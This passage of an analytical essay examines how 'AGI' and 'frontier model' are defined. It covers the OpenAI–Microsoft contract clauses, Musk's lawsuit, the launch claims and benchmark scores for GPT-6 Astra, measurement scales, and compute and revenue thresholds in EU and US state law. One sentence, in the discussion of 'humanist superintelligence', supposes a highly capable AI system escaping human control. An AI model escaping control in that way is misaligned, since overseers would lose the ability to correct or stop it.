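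Reports disagree about whether the profit condition replaced the board's old power. In The Decoder's account, a system had to pass both a work test and a profit test, which would have given Microsoft strong protection. Futurism instead describes a separate declaration of "sufficient AGI", for models able to generate the maximum profit. It also reports that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is a small part of "most economically valuable work", so such a declaration would have relied on a very loose reading of the 2019 wording. If the executives thought it might succeed, the profit condition had not ruled out declaring AGI without meeting it.

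### Why the vagueness became expensive

By 2025, according to OODA Loop's summary of another news report, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Each side's view suited its position in the contract, although both may have been sincere. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and that observers saw OpenAI's power to make one as leverage over the partnership.

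Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at roughly 20%. If that applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, the share was worth about $400 million in 2023 and more than $4 billion in 2025. A year's disagreement about whether AGI had arrived could also have cost one side ten times as much in 2025 as in 2023.

OpenAI could threaten to declare that it had reached AGI, but a court might later reject the declaration. Microsoft had clearer leverage because it could withhold consent for OpenAI's plan to convert its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, major decisions needed the approval of limited partners in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. New financing led by the investment group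 SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025.

### October 2025: a panel and a set of dates

The agreement of 28 October 2025 required an expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, so Microsoft no longer had to rely on a lawsuit to stop a premature one. The companies also separated Microsoft's rights so that AGI would end only some of them.

| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
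|---|---|
| Exclusive licence, and exclusive hosting of OpenAI's programming interface on Azure | On AGI |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period |

OpenAI still stood to gain from a declaration of AGI, since it could stop accruing revenue-share payments and sell more freely through other cloud providers. Microsoft would lose that income, its exclusivity and its access to research methods. But it would keep the models and products, including those built after AGI. The early agreements had given it no right to post-AGI models and products. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports Nadella's testimony on this change and adds that the restructuring removed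 the cap on Microsoft's returns.

Microsoft's rights to models after AGI did not cover those intended only for research or internal use, which the companies classed as research. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI, kept it in-house and denied Microsoft access once the panel had verified it. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to measurable thresholds on computing power, set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

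OpenAI and Microsoft worded the trigger less carefully, at least in public. In the announcement, exclusivity lasts until "AGI", the computing thresholds apply before AGI is "declared", and the revenue share lasts until the panel "verifies" it. Months could pass between those events. The full contract may resolve this ambiguity, but the companies did not publish it.

The parties also did not publish the definition that the panel would use, as Transformer pointed out. The reported profit test was a problem because its $100 billion figure came from the maximum that investors with capped returns could receive, and Microsoft's cap was now gone. The parties may have kept $100 billion as a fixed number, rewritten the test or returned to the 2019 wording. In August, two months before the agreement, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder noted, but the agreement still used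 it to decide when the revenue share ended.

### 2026: the trigger disappears

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly stated that nothing about the AGI clause had changed, including the definition of AGI, but they did not tell investors what that definition was. The powers to declare and verify AGI, and the consequences of a declaration, therefore remained as they had been since October.

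Two months later the companies removed most of the terms that depended on AGI. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technology can do. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling the models. Declaring AGI would therefore no longer end OpenAI's payments or put Microsoft's licence at risk.

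Both Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* describe this as the end of the AGI clause. This is probably right, although the companies' announcement did not use the word AGI. It also did not mention the panel or Microsoft's access to research methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether a verified declaration would still end that access.

The immediate cause of the renegotiation was apparently commercial. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft feared this would breach the existing contract. Under the October terms, Microsoft's exclusivity would have lasted until AGI. Renegotiating allowed OpenAI to offer its products on other clouds without having to prove it had reached AGI.

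Over seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit test, appointed a panel, set expiry dates and then removed the trigger from the main terms. They did not describe more precisely what an AGI system must be able to do in any version that has become public. This is good evidence for the innocent explanation of the vague wording, since the companies had opposing interests and capable lawyers, and both would have benefited from a test they trusted. OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI looks more strategic, because OpenAI kept it for six years and gave it up in a deal that required Microsoft's consent.

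### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

While Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused it of having already reached AGI and refusing to admit it. In *Complaint*, filed in a California state court, Musk (2024) alleged that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked the court to rule that it was AGI, and also to rule on Q*, a rumoured successor. He argued that the new board, chosen with Microsoft's blessing, would have "every reason to delay" a declaration and would put it off indefinitely.

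As evidence, he cited GPT-4's scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate school applicants. He also cited Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that the model could reasonably be considered an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

This falls short of the definition in the 2019 contract, which was not yet public. The word "incomplete" weakens Musk's case. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a system can run a legal case without supervision, which is closer to what "highly autonomous" requires. Musk also claimed only that GPT-4 beat humans at a "wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, while the contract required "most" economically valuable work. Elsewhere in the complaint, he described AGI more loosely as a machine with human-like intelligence for a wide variety of tasks. GPT-4 came much closer to meeting that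 description, but Microsoft's licence did not depend on it.

His argument about the board was stronger. Messages about candidate directors that later became public support his suspicion that Microsoft influenced who joined it. But reports that OpenAI executives were considering a declaration in 2025 count against the prediction that they would always put it off. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI once doing so could get it better terms.

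No court ruled on the claim. Musk withdrew the state case in June 2024 and sued in federal court that August. In its April 2025 response, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", leaving out autonomy, economic value and the word "most". This wording was careless, since Musk had argued that GPT-4 already outperformed humans. But it was hardly a new official definition, because lawyers often use shorthand in the opening lines of a filing.

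By the time the federal case reached trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026, the dispute was about whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that it wasn't "a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The Information described AGI as ever-present at the trial but hardly discussed directly. According to Fortune (2026), Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone.

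On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the judge accepted the advisory verdict and immediately dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Neither she nor the jury decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal. DW reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing of his suit was a question of fact. An appeal over timing would also not settle what AGI means.

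### Whether the Charter still stands

Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of how OpenAI would operate, the day before the trial opened and the Microsoft amendment appeared. The mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but Altman did not define AGI or repeat the promise to stop competing and assist a rival. He wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This covers more situations than the old promise, because no rival has to be ahead. It also commits OpenAI to much less, because Altman did not specify what would start such a period or promise that OpenAI would stop competing.

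Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. OpenAI may well act that way, but it has not formally withdrawn its promise to do so. The 2018 Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with its definition and the promise intact. Altman committed in the new principles to being transparent about "when, how, and why" they change, but he did not explain what had happened to the old promise. A rival close to AGI would have to ask OpenAI whether the promise still applied, and OpenAI could choose either answer.

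## AGI in public claims, and attempts to make it measurable

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Four months earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken AGI out of the main terms of their contract. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

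Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that in September 2026 Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, a judgment the first contract had reserved for OpenAI's board.

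Altman used the word less consistently. In July, as Fortune (2026) reports, he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", an older term for the point at which machines improve too fast for people to predict what follows. In *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, a TIME interview by Heath (2026), he forecast that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Days before the launch, he dismissed AGI as "like an irrelevant marketing term". The fullest version of that remark is in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that draws on the Guardian. He probably made it in Sources' podcast episode *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, which lists "reaching AGI" among its topics. The day before the launch, he used the word again, telling Axios (2026) that a model inventing new things was "a very AGI-like thing".

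The TIME forecast comes true if Altman decides to call something AGI, and it contains no other test. It is also hard to reconcile with Brockman's claim, because Altman seems to have put AGI some months away when Astra was almost ready for release.

Altman had been both dismissing the term "AGI" and using it for some time. In January 2025 he called it "a very sloppy term" in an interview summarised in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. The same month, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, as Goldman (2025) recalls in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*.

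It is unclear whether the end of the Microsoft clause made OpenAI's executives freer with the term AGI. The newsletter Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the contract amendment and Brockman's welcome, but declines to infer a motive from the dates. That seems right, because Altman was already careless with the term while the clause was in force. In late 2025, according to Windows Central, he suggested on a podcast that AGI might have arrived unnoticed and admitted that "we never defined that". In a Forbes profile quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then explained a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Brockman went further by attaching the claim to a product launch. But Astra was also a much stronger model than its predecessors, so he might have made the same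 claim with the clause still in place.

The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as "generally smarter than humans", the wording on the company's website, rather than the Charter's test of economically valuable work. Someone could at least begin to check the Charter's test, one occupation at a time. "Smarter" offers no such starting point, and a model could qualify by solving harder mathematics than almost anyone while being unable to do an office job. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, recalls the Charter's definition as covering "all" such work, a wording that would make Brockman's claim plainly false, whereas "most" leaves it arguable.

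### What the launch scores measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Of the three, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a test of general intelligence. François Chollet, who began the ARC series, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions.

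Astra scored 99.9% with an elaborate harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and gives it tools. Forlini reports that it scored 66% with the test's standard harness, which is still more than double the 30% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and far above the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best. The elaborate harness therefore added 34 points, a large part of the result. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, points out that Nvidia had reported 100% on all 183 public levels in August, using its own agent architecture. A definition that refers to "systems", as the Charter's does, needs to specify whether the harness is part of the system.

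Astra was less dominant on ordinary computer work. Franzen reports that it scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday tasks in desktop software, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes per task.

Tech Trenches noticed that the announcement and the system card both left out GDPval, the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of the Charter's definition. GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The newsletter concedes that a high score would not have proved much, because the tasks are single assignments and a job lasts for months. This is also clear from OpenAI's earlier results. In December 2025 it reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in about 71% of comparisons. Anyone who took "most economically valuable work"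 to mean more than half the tasks on GDPval, counting ties, could have announced AGI then, nine months before Brockman did.

### Replacing the word

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people offering them, and that their vagueness helps executives avoid accountability. If so, companies that abandon the word would likely remain vague about what they are building. Some have, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, became more specific.

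In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejected the term "AGI" as imprecise and associated with hype, and instead listed the properties of what he called "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

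Amodei's list of properties makes clear whether plumbing counts, which the Charter does not, and it lets critics identify which property a model lacks. But Amodei supplied no test for being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and no rule for a system with all the properties but one. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Checking that forecast will require deciding whether a model qualifies if it is better than Nobel laureates at mathematics but worse at writing novels.

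Meta and Microsoft switched to the term "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known definition of the term is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Mark Zuckerberg, who has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, announced in July 2025 that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He described what it would do for its users, such as helping them pursue their goals, but said little about how anyone would know it had been achieved. A very good AI assistant built into a pair of glasses might fit Zuckerberg's description and still fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

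Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, days after the revised OpenAI agreement had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. He meant very advanced AI that always serves people, often in a single field such as medicine. Confining the claim to one field makes it much easier to test, because researchers can compare a system's diagnoses with doctors', but it gives up the generality that made AGI a distinct goal. The requirement that the AI serve people also means that a system that escaped human control would fail the definition however capable it was, so nobody could use the term to warn about such a system.

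Altman has also suggested testing for superintelligence by asking whether a system could run the United States, a major company or a large scientific laboratory better than any person, even one assisted by AI. The comparison is clear, but no one will test it by giving an AI system the presidency.

Google DeepMind still uses the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, usually means a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. This is stricter than the Charter's definition because a system that lacks even one of those abilities doesn't qualify. The company has also done more than its rivals to define degrees of AGI.

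### Scales in place of a finish line

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, rate AI systems by their generality (narrow or general) and their performance compared with adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rate the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only Emerging.

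Separating performance from generality clears up a good deal of confusion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people who talk about AGI now mean superintelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

*Levels of AGI* still gives no way to compute a model's level. Its percentiles apply to a list of tasks that nobody had drawn up, and Morris and colleagues left open what proportion of the tasks a system must master. Suppose the list had 100 tasks and a model beat the median professional at 85 of them but failed the other 15 completely. Whether the model is Competent AGI would depend on the proportion required. DeepMind used the scale anyway in a 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety, which concentrates on the 99th-percentile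 level, by then called "Exceptional", and restricts it to non-physical tasks.

In March 2026 DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which proposes a way to measure models' cognitive abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) and social cognition. Evaluators would test a model on each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and see where the model falls in the distribution of human scores. This produces a profile of the model across the faculties, so evaluators don't have to decide how to weight one faculty against another. DeepMind also offered prizes for new tests, because several of the faculties lacked good ones.

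OpenAI's scale is simpler. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had told staff about five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can help with invention) and organisations (AI that can do the work of one). OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. It published no tests for moving between stages, and they need not arrive in order. For example, Axios reports that Astra helped to improve a mathematical result about gaps between prime numbers, which looks like stage four, but it also failed more than a quarter of its OSWorld tasks, which suggests that stage three is unfinished. Altman said in the January 2025 interview that the stages were meant to give "more specific grounding" than a yes-or-no question about AGI, and acknowledged that some people would call any one of the five stages AGI.

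The most detailed attempt to score AGI is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored two OpenAI models on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of human intelligence tests.

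| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Outsiders can apply the definition of AGI proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues to a model and get a numerical score. Their table also shows no progress in long-term memory from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as neither model could learn something and remember it days later. They describe how developers disguise such gaps, for instance by letting a model reread a very long transcript instead of remembering it.

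The total is less informative than the individual scores. Adding the scores gives a point for hearing the same weight as a point for memory, so a model could reach 90 without being able to remember any past conversation. The other standard average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives both models zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a total can hide a crippling weakness. The list of abilities may also not suit machines. Psychologists derived it from correlations among people, who tend to be good at several related tasks or at none of them, and nobody has shown that machines' abilities group together in the same way. A score of 100 would still not satisfy the Charter, because it represents the abilities of a well-educated adult, who does not outperform nurses, electricians and tax lawyers at their own jobs.

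### One model, opposite verdicts

More measurement would not settle every dispute about whether a model is AGI. Two researchers Musser interviewed would reach opposite conclusions about Astra even if both accepted every score OpenAI published, because they use different tests for AGI.

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas's test is whether a model can handle an open-ended set of requests. Astra passes comfortably, since it can format a contract, lay out a circuit board and build a 3D game, but the much weaker models of 2023 also passed.

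Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, wants a system that is more compact than a human being, has read far less, and learns and reasons better. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips to pretrain Astra, in its largest training run so far. Astra fails this standard, and would fail it even with full marks on every benchmark, because Bach cares about how a system acquired its abilities. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, include among their principles that a system should be judged by what it can do, regardless of the process behind it.

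Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that the model only does things he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark, though an employer who pays by the hour might reasonably count its speed as outperforming a human.

### Whether AGI can be a milestone at all

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a better definition would not help, because no definition can be checked early and also guarantee that something important follows. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear test, which was easy to observe and had immediate strategic consequences. If AGI is defined by what a system can do in tests, reaching it need not change much, because firms and public bodies take years, often decades, to reorganise around a new technology. If it is defined by economic effects,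 nobody can recognise it until those effects have happened, which is too late for a warning.

OpenAI's executives have come close to conceding both parts of this. Late in 2024 Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less" (Heath, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*). At the Astra briefing, Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to about when he was speaking. According to Forlini, he also told reporters that it had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single moment he once predicted.

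The argument is weaker where a capability can do harm without spreading through the economy. A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous even if only one company has it. Earlier OpenAI models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, and Siegler thinks this kind of self-improvement, if it accelerates, will matter far more than any declaration of AGI. It would not depend on hospitals or banks adopting anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that hacking and automated AI research are specific capabilities that can be defined and tested without mentioning AGI. Their thesis about AGI would then stand, but they would be conceding that some capability milestones are worth having.

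Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They say the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They also say it lets researchers put off deciding what sort of generality they need and for whom, which the paper calls "generality debt". The paper favors several specific goals instead, chosen by a wider range of people.

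Defenders of the term AGI can point to its history. Goertzel recalls that during the lull in AI research in the 1990s, colleagues thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines "was a nutcase." The few who persisted later used AGI as a shared name for their work, and they could read each other's papers without agreeing on the details. Morris and colleagues argue, more practically, that researchers and policymakers need a common language for comparing systems and anticipating risks. Both arguments hold as long as the people using the term never have to agree that AGI has been reached. Microsoft and OpenAI did have to agree, and they eventually removed the term from their contract.

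## Which models count as "frontier"

OpenAI and Microsoft were able to remove AGI from the main terms of their agreement once it caused trouble. "Frontier" is harder to drop, because companies use the word to decide which releases get a published safety report, and legislators now use it to decide which developers have legal duties. Some definitions are based on how a model compares with the best existing models, and others on how much computation was used to train it.

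### Comparison with the best existing models

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same month, those four and three other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports on significant new models. The commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant more powerful than models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

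Under a definition like this, the threshold rises with every stronger release. Suppose the best released model scores 80 on an agreed index, and a company is about to release one that scores 79. The company doesn't have to report on that model, even though it might have been the strongest in the world three months earlier. A company with two new models can release the stronger one first and report only on that. No such index exists, and nobody has settled how to rank a model that leads in biology but comes third in everything else, so "overall" is vague in much the same way as the Charter's "most".

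The relative test has a sensible basis, since someone who wants help with a cyberattack will presumably use the best model available, so a weaker one adds little danger. This holds only if the weaker model isn't much cheaper, its safeguards are no worse, and nobody can download it and remove them. A developer would have to test the model to know how its safeguards compare, but developers don't have to report any tests of models below the threshold.

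### Three releases in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest and best model for chat. In the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". It explained that the model had no new frontier capabilities and did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI soon removed the phrase without giving a reason in the revised card. The label had no practical effect, since OpenAI published the card anyway, but the case shows how far a definition based on size can diverge from one based on dangerous abilities.

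Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, called it its most intelligent model and opened it to free users within days. The model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, followed about three weeks after the launch. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and meant to gather feedback before a full launch. Doshi said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model was generally available. Google could hardly have denied that its most intelligent model was a frontier model, so it explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental", another term it had not defined.

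OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, added that it brought no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, the company's best reasoning model at the time.

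Under the 2023 White House wording, OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, because stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were already on the market when it came out. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had published a system card eight months before. The capability threshold for reporting had risen as competitors' models improved, and software developers got a more capable model with less documentation.

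In each of these cases, the company chose its own label and comparison, and nobody outside had the power to object. That is a problem even though none of the cases shows a company using a label to hide a bad result. OpenAI even volunteered an unflattering comparison for GPT-4.5.

### Counting computation

A fixed threshold is meant to stop companies from choosing which of their models count as frontier. The threshold of 10^26 operations became prominent in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report models above it to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several states have since put the same number into law.

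| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" | None | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | 1 January 2027 |

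The EU uses a relative definition. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Crossing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, and may argue that the model does not meet the test. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note, points out that the notice may be due before training ends and that the developer has to make the case. The Commission applies the test, and can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

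Developers whose older models were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California uses training compute to decide whether a model is covered. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, and only large ones must publish a safety framework. A start-up with no revenue could therefore use investors' money to train the most capable model in the world and have only the lighter duties.

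California legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to a State Assembly analysis. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the computing threshold. Companies have little room to dispute a numerical definition once it is set, so anyone with an interest in the result has to influence the number beforehand. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, welcomed its exemption for smaller companies and wants any federal law to cover only the largest developers.

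New York amended its RAISE Act to adopt California's wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended act uses revenue instead. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's summary, says it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that also uses a $500 million revenue test. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes it as mirroring the California and New York acts.

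### A model between the two thresholds

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. "Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those add to the computation. By the usual rule of thumb:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nine times the European threshold and 10% short of the American one. The developer then spends another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training makes successful approaches more likely. If this later training counts, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the American threshold too.

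Computing power used to modify a model after its original training run also counts toward the threshold. SB 53 includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording. The EU also counts cumulative computation, and a recital to the AI Act extends this to generating synthetic training data. A developer that planned only for the first run could cross the American threshold months later, while improving a finished model.

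The count is also inexact, which matters near the threshold. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate it, one from the model's architecture, as above, and one from the hardware. For the hardware method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they actually achieved. Running 20,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations a second for 130 days at 40% of peak gives about 9 × 10^25 operations. At 45%, the total is just over 10^26. An engineer could easily make an honest error of five percentage points, or deliberately choose the more convenient figure.

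### Distilled and modified models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the RAISE bill as introduced in the New York State Assembly, a model distilled from a frontier model counted as frontier itself, however little computation it used. The amended definitions contain no such clause, and neither do California's.

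Training a small model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the large model in the previous example generated half of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 5 × 10^12 tokens would take another 10^25 FLOP. If the developer counts this compute, as the European recital suggests it should, the total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the small model is over the EU threshold. If the developer doesn't count it, the model is under the EU threshold, and it is under the California and New York thresholds in both cases.

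The deleted clause applied to small models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the large one, which would have brought back the vagueness that a FLOP count avoids. A regulator would also have needed to find out whose output a company had trained on.

If a different company does the later training, the EU guidelines make it responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. In the example, a third is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outside company that added 1.5 × 10^25 would not qualify. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach a third, and that the original figure may be unknown.

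Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for that case. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier's threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP is more than four times that limit. So whether the outside company has duties could depend on whether the original developer kept its figures secret.

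California's text could leave a frontier model without a frontier developer in this case. The combined total of 1.05 × 10^26 would make the modified model a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and on the most natural reading neither company meets that definition. New York's definition excludes companies that merely host a model or build applications on it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

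Developers also keep some discretion. Both states require a report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one, but large developers define in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. If OpenAI released GPT-4.1 today, it could no longer use the existence of a better model as a reason to skip the report. It could still skip the report if training had used less than 10^26 operations, or if it judged the model to be a minor revision of a previous one. OpenAI has not published the training figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have to publish a report.

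### Models for internal use

A company may also never release its most capable model. California and New York require a developer to report on a specific model when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from public records laws. A developer could therefore use a model for a year to build its successor without the public learning that the first model existed.

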